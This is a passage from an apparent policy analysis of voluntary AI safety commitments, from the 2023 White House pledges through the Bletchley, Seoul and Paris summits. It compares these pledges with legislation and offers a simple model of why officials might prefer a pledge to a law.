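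The phrase "bridge to government action" appears only in September, but the July documents contain stronger evidence that officials saw the pledges as temporary. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, as one would expect of a stopgap. An official who wanted credit could also accept temporary pledges, since he could claim the credit in July and, if something went wrong later, point out that he had always asked for more.

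The fact sheets were less accurate about what the companies had promised. The White House wrote that they would test "their AI systems before their release" and did not mention the frontier limit. It also wrote that users would know when content is AI-generated, but Ee and O'Brien point out that the detailed commitment covers only sound and pictures. At least one news report, Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), repeated the error by saying that AI-generated text would be marked too. The White House was candid that the pledges were voluntary, but anyone who read only the fact sheet would have thought that the companies had promised more than they had.

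Experts thought the pledges "were already reflected in the practices of the companies involved", according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Bloomberg Government wrote that the package formalised and expanded some existing measures. A White House official told FedScoop and other outlets that the commitments would change what companies did in some cases. These accounts are compatible, because the official claimed only some changes, despite having every reason to claim more.

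Some of the pledges overlapped with what companies were already doing. OpenAI had asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and in April it had begun paying people who reported ordinary software flaws. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, used a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August as its example of outside testing. Several of the companies had agreed to take part by 4 May. They also had commercial reasons to protect their model weights from theft. Publishing safety results for every significant model was probably a bigger change, because companies did this unevenly at the time.

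The word "secured" is therefore accurate about the promises, but nobody has shown that it is accurate about the conduct. To find out, someone would have needed a record of what each company did before and after. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly for this reason. In July 2023 the White House could not give Axios a timeline for companies to report on themselves or for anyone else to check. (What the companies went on to do varied a good deal.)

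### What a statute needs

It takes time to bring experts into the government, give regulators authority over companies, and make the measures last. Zients told Axios (2023) that all three required legislation, which a promise could not replace.

A statute needs definitions that a judge can apply, whereas a company can promise to test any model "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" because nobody will go to court over the phrase. For Biden's executive order of October 2023, his lawyers had to define which models were covered, and they set reporting duties for those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. European legislators chose 10²⁵ as the threshold above which they presume a model poses systemic risk. The tenfold difference suggests that neither number had a very strong justification.

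Legislators also have to agree on which problem they are solving. The bills before Congress in July 2023 included one on AI and biological weapons and the No Robot Bosses Act. Other lawmakers wanted licences for AI companies, a new federal agency or data privacy rules. The New York Times reported that some lawmakers worried mostly about consumers and others about losing a race with China. The White House pledges contain nothing on payment for copyright owners, disclosure of training data or lost jobs. Leaving these issues out made agreement much easier. In Congress, each issue has its own lobby and often its own committee.

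A federal bill then has to get through committee in both chambers, and a majority in each must approve identical wording. In the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. That October the House had no Speaker for three weeks and couldn't pass anything, while Biden's staff kept drafting his executive order. Even with Republicans holding both chambers and the presidency in April 2026, the Trump administration's proposed framework for an AI law faced "an uphill climb" in Congress, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

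The White House admitted in 2023 that it had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, who ran its science and technology office, told Axios that this was "a bad place to be in". A regulator would have needed staff who could assess safety, and Congress would have had to fund them. Under the pledges the companies did the testing, so the government could begin without hiring anyone. This saved a great deal of time, but officials had to rely on the companies to report the results.

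The pledges came quickly partly because few people had to agree to them. The White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but only the companies could stop the announcement. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people without a profit motive should have had a larger role, and that companies should not lead the conversation. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The seven companies also had to accept the same text, and the New York Times called the result "largely the lowest common denominator".

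### Five timetables

The dates below run from the first public step to the day a measure took effect.

| Measure | First public step | Adopted | Took effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | May 2023, meeting with chief executives | July 2023 | July 2023 | 2.5 |
| Biden's executive order | July 2023, White House confirms that it is writing one | October 2023 | October 2023, with tasks due over the next year | about 3 |
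| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021, European Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| UK AI bill | July 2024, King's Speech | No bill yet | – | more than 28 so far |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025, bill introduced | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable. Nobody publicly proposed a pledge on 4 May 2023, and officials had surely thought about an executive order before they mentioned it. But moving the first two dates back by a month or two would not change the conclusion.

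The executive order was nearly as fast as the pledges and was legally binding, at least on federal agencies. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Zients as saying that Biden told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their tasks, and those on safety and security came first. The order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the pledges. A new president cannot revoke a company's promise and may see little reason to try.

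The European figure of 51 months slightly overstates the delay. The Commission made its proposal before ChatGPT's release and included no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Those rules still took effect only 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026. Bloomberg Government reported in July 2023 that European leaders saw a need for voluntary commitments until the law was in place. They already had a bill well on its way, so the stopgap explanation is more convincing in their case than in Washington's.

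The British government has promised an AI law but has not yet produced one. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, the new Labour government cautiously undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The speech of 13 May 2026 included no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). By October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

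The government did try an indirect route that month. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first was that the government had not yet defined the harms and acceptable risks, and the second was that it had no statutory power to access models.

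Then, on 7 December 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a British AI law. He told the BBC that such a law could cut the country off from the newest models. If ministers believe that, the obstacle is no longer a lack of parliamentary time, and waiting longer will not produce a bill.

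A law's main provisions can sometimes pass almost as quickly as a pledge can be secured. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025, but added its main duties for frontier developers only on 9 July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, 82 days later, compared with the 78 days the White House had needed to secure a pledge. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

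There are good reasons not to generalise from this case. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill of Wiener's in 2024, and a group of experts he asked for advice had reported shortly before the July changes, so much of the argument was already over. The law came into effect almost two years after the vetoed bill was introduced. Democrats also held the governorship and large majorities in both houses. But the case does show that the delay depends heavily on the legislature, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for a governor of California than for a president.

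### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that an official can pursue either a pledge or a law. Each has a chance of success *p*, takes *t* months and has a political value *V* to the official when it arrives. Let *d* be the share of that value left after each month of waiting. The official prefers the pledge when

p₁ · d^t₁ · V₁ > p₂ · d^t₂ · V₂

where 1 stands for the pledge and 2 for the law.

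This illustration uses p₁ = 0.9, t₁ = 2.5 months, p₂ = 0.3, t₂ = 30 months and d = 0.97. Only t₁ comes from the record, and the other values are guesses that seem reasonable for Washington in 2023. With a monthly discount of 0.97, a success one year away is worth about 31% less to the official than the same success today.

The pledge is then worth 0.9 × 0.97^2.5, or about 0.83 times V₁. The law is worth 0.3 × 0.97^30, or about 0.12 times V₂. The official therefore prefers the law only if V₂ is more than about 6.9 times V₁.

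The pledge's advantage comes more from its higher chance of success than from its shorter wait. It is three times as likely to succeed as the law, and the law's extra 27.5 months multiply that advantage by 2.3. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Change from the first example | How many times the pledge's value the law must be worth |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Official doesn't mind waiting (d = 1) | 3.0 |
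| Patient official (d = 0.99) | 4.0 |
| Impatient official (d = 0.95) | 12.3 |
| Law has a 60% chance | 3.5 |
| Law has a 10% chance | 20.8 |
| Law takes 12 months | 4.0 |
| Law takes 12 months and has a 50% chance | 2.4 |
| Law takes 51 months and has a 90% chance | 4.4 |

The row with a 12-month law and a 50% chance roughly represents California, where one of Wiener's two bills became law. The last row roughly represents the European Union, where the Commission could expect some version of its proposal to pass eventually. Under these guesses, a slow law that will probably pass is a better prospect than a faster one that probably won't.

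An official may also leave office before the law passes. In May 2023 Biden had about twenty months left in his term, so a law that took thirty months would have passed under whoever won the 2024 election. If he could benefit only while in office and was certain to leave, V₂ would be zero and he would choose the pledge however good the law was. If he thought he had an even chance of staying, the law would have to be worth 13.9 times as much as the pledge, instead of 6.9 times. These assumptions are somewhat too strict, since politicians can get some credit for proposing a bill and many care about how people remember them.

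The inequality also applies to an official who cares only about safety. For him, V is the harm that a measure prevents, and he discounts the future because companies may release dangerous models while he waits. V₂ does not fall to zero when he leaves office, because a law protects people just as well after he has gone. If the companies would have run the same tests without the pledge, V₁ is close to zero for him, and the law is clearly the better choice even if it is unlikely to pass. An official who wants credit gets it from the ceremony whether or not the pledge changes what companies do.

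### When the two are true alternatives

An official can usually pursue both a pledge and a law, although the discussion so far has assumed he must choose. Biden announced pledges, signed an executive order and asked Congress for a law within four months. If the pledge doesn't affect the law's chances of passing and there is time for both, an official should pursue each one that is worth the effort, and he doesn't need to compare their values.

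A president has limited time and can ask only so many favours of Congress, which can force a choice between seeking pledges and seeking a law. In 2023 this was probably a minor constraint, because the pledges took up White House staff time, while a bill would mostly have taken up legislators' time.

The other possibility is that the pledge makes a law less likely, perhaps because legislators decide that the problem can wait. People disagreed about this from the first day. Axios wrote that the pledges could give Congress a reason to go slowly on tougher bills, the New York Times wrote that they were unlikely to slow anything, and Ee and O'Brien left the question open. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* presented the company's commitments as a contribution to the debate over new laws, which would mean that they made a law more likely.

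Suppose that the law is worth ten times as much as the pledge, and keep the other numbers from the first example. The official loses by announcing the pledge only if it cuts the law's chance of passing from 30% to below about 9%. If the law had only a 10% chance to begin with, he would gain from announcing the pledge even if it reduced that chance to zero. But if the law is twelve months away and has a 50% chance, a fall to 38% is enough to make the pledge a mistake. A pledge is therefore most likely to do damage when a legislature is already close to passing a law.

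## How summit deadlines produced company pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

In 2023 the Biden administration could announce its company pledges whenever the companies agreed to them, but the British government had a deadline. In August that year it set the first AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, which left about ten weeks to find things that governments and companies would agree to.

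### What a fixed date does to an agreement

Summits on any subject put pressure on their hosts to deliver something. Leaders are busy and seldom meet, so there is "an extra onus for such gatherings to produce results", according to *The Apex of Influence* (2012), the Stanley Foundation's summary of a conference of summit experts. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter thought that "the simple fact of a meeting" often makes people want something notable to come out of it.

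Summit agreements often contain little because every government has to accept them. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that interest groups at home would let a leader accept. If seven governments have to approve a text, it must lie inside all seven win-sets, and the government with the narrowest one largely decides how much the text can contain. A fixed date leaves officials little time to persuade that government or wait for it to lose an election, so they have to drop the subject or find vaguer words.

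In May 2025 the G7 finance ministers dropped their traditional defence of free trade and toned down their references to Russia's war in Ukraine, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *G7 nations paper over differences on tariffs, Ukraine* (2025). At the leaders' summit a few weeks later, all seven agreed to short statements on subjects such as wildfires and migrant smuggling. The Canadian hosts put everything else in a chairman's statement, which did not need American agreement, according to Chatham House's *It's time to rethink the G7* (2025). Such a statement is the host's own account of the meeting, and nobody else has to sign it. The British government also issued one at Bletchley.

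Hosts also benefit when people expect little. During the 2018 G7 summit, Epstein, Donaldson and Delfs wrote that low expectations could let the leaders "cast any consensus as an achievement". (President Trump withdrew his support for the joint text hours after leaving.)

But a deadline can also force a real bargain. At Bonn in 1978, the leaders made an "ambitious, cross-issue deal" to promote growth and restrain energy use, according to Bayne and Putnam in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age*. They also summoned their trade negotiators from Geneva and pushed them enough to finish a long round of talks. Germany's central bank, finance ministry, banks and a coalition partner were all pressing the government to reject the economic stimulus in the deal, according to The Strategist's *Fulfilling the promise of international summits*. Putnam argued that the summit helped a minority inside the government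 that already wanted a stimulus. Similarly, an AI company's safety team that had been asking for written limits on dangerous models could tell the chief executive that the company needed them by the day of the summit.

Leaders find it easier to promise a result by a certain date than to deliver it. In 1990, 1991 and 1992, the G7 leaders promised to finish the Uruguay Round of world trade talks by the end of the year, and each time they failed because of disputes among themselves. Bayne's *The G7 Summit and the Reform of Global Institutions* calls this the worst example of its kind, but credits the 1993 summit with securing the decisive deal on market access.

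### Whether governments keep summit promises

*AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) describes failure to fulfil commitments as a significant criticism of G7 and G20 summits. The early record can look dismal or respectable, depending on the scale. Researchers score each promise from −1, when a government did the opposite of what it had promised, to +1, when it did everything. The 209 economic and energy promises of 1975 to 1989 averaged about 0.31. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999) interprets this as governments delivering roughly a third of what they had promised. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) converts the scale so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%, which makes the same result 66%.

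By their measure, compliance has averaged about 75% since 1989. But researchers choose which commitments to assess, and they focus on priorities. Leaders made 14 commitments at the first summit in 1975 and 214 in 2013, and researchers assessed 18 of the 2013 commitments. Kirton and Cormier also acknowledge that governments may have had other reasons for doing what they promised.

Kokotsis and Daniels report evidence that summits don't only produce easy promises. Researchers compared the early economic commitments with forecasts made at about the same time and found that leaders were mostly not promising things that would probably happen anyway. The promises were therefore ambitious, and governments kept them poorly.

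Officials have less reason to work on a promise once the leaders have gone home. An American official told Kokotsis and Daniels that "the energy falls off dramatically post-summit". Canada, which had a permanent office to follow up its summit promises, had a better record of keeping them than the United States, which had no such office. Bayne told them that ministers' meetings held soon after a summit helped most with compliance.

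A near deadline in the text may also help. Kirton and Cormier report that in studies of G7 health promises, each covering only 30 to 46 promises, compliance was higher for commitments with a one-year timetable and lower for those with a timetable of several years. The Global Solutions Initiative likewise says distant timetables strongly inhibit G20 compliance. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026) puts compliance at 76% for climate commitments with a deadline of any length, close to the general average. The evidence therefore only slightly favours short deadlines, and all of it concerns governments, since no one has shown that companies behave the same way.

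### What companies published before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. The request covered nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what dangerous abilities would make a company slow down or pause its work.

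The government asked seven companies for their AI safety policies, according to *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The seventh company, Inflection AI, was not on the government's list that day.

British officials published their own paper on good practice at the same time. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) described the practices in its notes to editors as a "point of reference" rather than mandatory policy.

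Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the two sets of documents in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They split the government's paper into 42 practices and gave each company two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that officials had worded it too vaguely. No company had prepared for the worst cases of misuse in the way the government recommended, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

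These scores partly measure how well each company wrote its answer. The companies also may not have seen the 42 practices beforehand, since the government published them on the same day. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have misunderstood a question about training data.

The review is more useful on capability scaling. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a policy on when it would stop scaling by the time of the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced one without publishing it, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished document.

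Donelan's request required very little of the government and let outsiders compare six sets of policies. Much of what the companies published described what they already did, which isn't a pledge because they hadn't promised to continue. So far, the summit's deadline had led companies to disclose their policies but make few promises.

### What Sunak said had been agreed

On the second day of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing. In his closing speech, he announced a "landmark agreement" between them to test new models together before companies released them (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In the press release, he called it a "historic agreement" and added that companies should not "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*,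 2023).

*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government document behind these remarks, is subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". It names ten countries, the European Union and nine AI companies (ten if Google and Google DeepMind count separately), but it is not an agreement that they signed. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing, announced a "shared objective" and expressed a "shared ambition". No company promises to hand over a model to anyone by any date.

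The strongest sentence on testing is that external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". It appears in a passage that makes governments responsible for seeing that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gives most of the responsibility to the United States, where nearly all the companies had their headquarters. Britain needed something more if it was to test American models. Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", but he gave no terms for this access, and the chair's statement doesn't mention it.

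China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the political statement that all the countries present issued on the first day, but it took no part in the statement on testing. Sunak described this accurately, attributing the testing agreement to "like-minded governments" and claiming Chinese support only for the declaration.

His officials went a little further than he did, writing in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of models before release. A week after the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they were proud of "what the UK has achieved".

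The British government exaggerated more than the Biden administration had. The White House overstated the scope of eight promises that companies had actually made. In the text that Sunak called an agreement, companies only acknowledged that testing was important. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was less enthusiastic, saying in the British government's own press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

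Still, Sunak built a testing body, which he would not have needed if he had wanted only a headline. The AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money. Its first milestone was to be ready to assess the models that companies would release in 2024. Earlier pledges had no comparable public body behind them, so Bletchley does well on the test of money and a duty to check. But although the institute had staff and a budget, it had no legal right to see a model and depended on promises that the companies had not published. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to give access before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

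### The Seoul text

At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit. The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, nearly three weeks after that deadline. That day the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Bletchley statement, the commitments are promises by companies.

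The introduction to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* sets the deadline. Each company undertakes to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". A company may change its approach because the science is changing, but it must tell the public what it changed and why.

The introduction also repeats older commitments. The companies affirm that they will follow eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments of July 2023 in the same order. Nine of the 16 companies had already made these commitments in Washington, so they were only reaffirming them in this part of the Seoul text.

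The new material comes in eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

The first five paragraphs describe how a company should manage a model's risks. The company should assess them before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should set thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It should also keep investing in its ability to do all this. The most striking promise is in the fourth paragraph, where companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risks below the thresholds.

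The second outcome, accountability, has only one paragraph. In it, companies promise to keep the first five commitments and to give people inside the company the roles and resources to do so. The accountability is therefore internal, and the text provides for no inspector or complaints procedure.

Companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which is also for the company to judge. They should share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home government. The text defines this as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so Britain was home to none of the 16. Finally, companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company could comply by writing that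 none do.

### Who decides what is intolerable

The promise to stop depends entirely on thresholds that each company sets for itself. The company "should" seek input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody can overrule it. It may develop and deploy a model further only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and the company makes that judgement too. The law firm Freshfields saw this at once, writing in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company would publish the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable.

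Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that could help a biology student make a known dangerous virus, and another sets its threshold at a model that could help the student make a virus worse than any now known. Both train models that can help with the known virus but not the worse one, and neither can find a safeguard that works. The first company must withhold its model, but the second can release its model immediately and still keep its promise.

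The text limits this freedom somewhat. A company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that set an absurdly high threshold would therefore have to defend it in public, and journalists and rivals could compare its reasoning with other companies'. This is a mild constraint on a company that cares about its reputation.

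The announcement made the promise sound firmer than it was. The opening summary of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) stated that companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which suggests that someone had decided what "sufficiently" means. Further down, officials described the thresholds accurately but did not explicitly say that companies would make the final decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* then reported "specific agreed-upon thresholds", although no such thresholds existed.

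Governments had not agreed on thresholds either. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union only "set the ambition" of developing proposals for shared ones before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. China joined the discussions but did not sign the statement. Donelan said companies would set the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would collaborate on deciding where risks become severe.

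Letting each company set its own thresholds probably made an agreement possible by 21 May. Sixteen firms with very different businesses, including some that give their model weights away, were unlikely to settle on one definition of an intolerable risk in six months. G7 negotiators also use vaguer wording to reach agreement, but here the companies had to define their thresholds later and publish them. That makes the Seoul text better than a typical communiqué, whose vague phrases nobody has to define.

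An official could also sincerely cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to let companies propose their own thresholds, but that uncertainty doesn't explain why no outsider could reject a bad one. In May 2024 nobody knew how to measure most of these risks well, and a common threshold might have been wrong for every company.

### How much of the "historic first" was new

The British government put "Historic first" at the top of its press release, and Sunak called it "a world first" to have so many companies from so many places agree to the same commitments. The claim about geography was fair, since the White House pledges of 2023 came almost entirely from American companies. The Seoul list had nine American companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United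 Arab Emirates. Freshfields considered the presence of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant because the two countries regulate technology so differently.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories at Seoul, and several of China's largest AI developers, including Alibaba and Baidu, did not sign. Five of the 16 had taken part in neither the White House pledges nor the Bletchley statement: the two South Korean companies, the two Emirati organisations and Zhipu.

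The press release also described the commitments as "building on Bletchley agreements with expanded list of signatories". This wording implied that companies had signed the chair's statement at Bletchley six months earlier, but they had signed nothing on testing there.

The table compares the terms.

| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
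| Form | Promises by companies | Host's account of a meeting | Promises by companies |
| Companies | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Date by which companies must produce something | None | None | Framework due by the Paris summit |
| Level of risk at which a company must act | None | None | Thresholds set by each company |
| Promise to hold back a model | None | None | Yes, if risks stay above the company's own thresholds |
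| Testing by governments | None | Governments to see that outsiders test models before and after release | Companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate" |

The most important addition at Seoul was the promise to hold back a model, which the White House commitments had lacked. The companies accepted, at least in principle, that some models should not exist. But the text on government testing became weaker. The Bletchley statement said that external tests "should" take place, whereas the Seoul text listed them as one kind of evidence that a company should take into account. If officials were learning what to ask for, as the stopgap explanation predicts, they learned it about thresholds but seem to have accepted less on access.

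The duty to publish a framework was apparently new for 13 of the 16 companies, among them Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. The British government acknowledged this by writing that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

### The announcement and the calendar

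The governments announced the pledges as two days of talks began, so the talks cannot have produced them. The press release contains 22 statements of support besides those of the three ministers, and 13 of the 16 companies supplied one. Officials must have collected these statements in advance. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, mentioned Meta's latest model in his statement and asked for fewer overlapping international initiatives, but did not refer directly to the commitments.

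On 22 May, the day after the announcement, Sunak called a general election for 4 July (DW, *UK's Rishi Sunak calls general election for July 4*, 2024). His party was far behind in the polls. Anyone who thinks politicians use pledges to win votes will be tempted to see the timing as evidence, but it may be a coincidence.

The timing of the Seoul summit doesn't show whether Sunak wanted electoral credit for the AI pledges or was simply keeping to the timetable set at Bletchley in November 2023. Most people expected an autumn election, according to the BBC's *Rishi Sunak announces UK general election for Thursday 4 July* (2024), and South Korea, the co-host, had already held its parliamentary election in April. If Sunak had hoped that voters would notice the pledges, calling the election during the summit hurt that aim, because news of it displaced nearly everything else. However, he had to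 face the voters by January 2025, so anything he announced in 2024 would come before an election.

Sunak's government gave little sign that a law would follow. Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first", but did not mention a law. Some of the supporters whom the government quoted did link the commitments to regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The stopgap explanation describes the two men's view well, but it is harder to attribute to the ministry.

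The British government then added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list on Friday 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so the four companies had accepted a duty that was due in three days. Officials may have saved up the names to have something to announce, or the companies may have decided because the date was approaching. Either way, the summit determined the timing, since nothing about the companies' models is known to have changed that week.

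By then the people who had announced the pledges could no longer do much about them. Sunak had lost the election and Donelan had lost her seat. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-chaired the Seoul meeting with Sunak, was suspended from office after South Korea's parliament impeached him. France had inherited a deadline that other governments had set. The British institute and its civil servants were still at work, but a minister at the Seoul meeting could take credit for a framework and leave someone else to follow up with the companies.

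### What the deadline achieved

A defender of the Seoul summit could accept nearly all of this and still think the summit was worthwhile. Before it, most of the 16 companies had never promised to say publicly which risks would make them stop. At Seoul, each promised to publish a document doing so by 10 February 2025. Anyone could check whether that document existed, without access to a model or permission from the company. The summit calendar encouraged vague wording, but it also provided the deadline. Without a French summit to aim for, the companies might have promised to publish frameworks without setting a date.

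The date was also well chosen, if companies respond to deadlines as governments seem to. It was less than nine months away, and deadlines within one year worked best in the studies of G7 health promises. The deadline may have had some effect. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to include frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies.

The due date is the best evidence from either summit that pledges offer some early protection, and it is hard to explain by credit-claiming alone. Sunak could have claimed his "world first" without one, and setting it created a risk that companies would embarrass the hosts by missing it. The risk to Sunak himself was small, because any embarrassment would come in another country and, as it turned out, after he had left office.

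Outsiders could check on 10 February whether a company had published thresholds, but not whether a model in training had crossed one. A company could also fully meet the deadline with a framework whose thresholds no model was likely to reach for years.

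## How hosts chose what to announce in Paris, New Delhi and Scotland

Emmanuel Macron hosted two AI meetings in Paris. At the first, in February 2025, he mostly announced investment. At the second, in November 2026, he announced promises by AI companies to disclose risks, support outside evaluation and build ways to shut down their models. The host and city were the same, so the difference must come from changes in what AI could do, in what Macron needed politically, or both.

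### Money at the summit of February 2025

The safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul were due on 10 February 2025, the day the AI Action Summit opened. But much of the news that morning was about Macron's announcement, on television the evening before, that investors would spend €109 billion on AI in France. Science|Business described the money as meant for infrastructure. Macron compared the total to Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that President Trump had presented in January. France has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so the two figures are roughly equal per head.

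| Announcement | Size | Who promised it | How new it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in France | €109 billion | The United Arab Emirates (€30–50 billion), the Canadian investor Brookfield (€20 billion) and others | Unclear, because the total did not separate new projects from planned ones |
| InvestAI, for the whole EU | €200 billion | Private investors (€150 billion) and the European Commission (€50 billion) | The first public money was to come from existing EU programmes |
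| Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest | $400 million at first, with a target of $2.5 billion | Governments including France, charitable foundations, and companies including Google | New organisation |
| ROOST, which makes free online safety tools | $27 million | Foundations and companies including Google, OpenAI and Roblox | New organisation |
| Coalition on the environmental impact of AI | No sum | 37 technology companies, with states and international bodies | New coalition |

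Even the largest part of the €109 billion, the Emirati investment, was vague, since the top of its range was €20 billion above the bottom. The French government also announced some of the money twice. In May 2025, at the annual investment fair Choose France, it announced about €37 billion of projects, but about €17 billion of that consisted of firmer plans for things it had announced in February. Officials were open about this, and a project does become firmer when somebody chooses a site and signs a contract.

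Announcing investment suited Macron that winter. The National Assembly had brought down his prime minister in December, and he had no majority to pass difficult legislation. Neither a foreign investor's promise nor a company pledge needs a vote in parliament. France also had spare electricity that data centres could use. In 2024 it exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, largely thanks to its nuclear power stations. At the summit Macron promoted this supply with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

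A data centre is also much easier to take credit for than a safety test. Mayhew argued that congressmen liked dams because a dam stands in somebody's district. The Emirati campus will likewise be visible to local people, who may or may not be grateful for it. Its investors later chose a site at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris.

The organisers of the Paris summit had dropped "safety" from the event's name. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" meant the adoption of AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the summit as a platform where companies including SAP and Spotify argued for wider use of AI.

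France's leaders were wary of regulating frontier models before they hosted the 2025 summit. In November 2023, a few weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, the French government joined Germany and Italy in proposing that the EU rely on codes of conduct for such models instead of fixed duties in the AI Act. Mistral, the leading French developer, was then seven months old. Macron's limited interest in safety in 2025 continued his government's earlier preference for light rules for a French company, and as host it could now choose the summit's subject.

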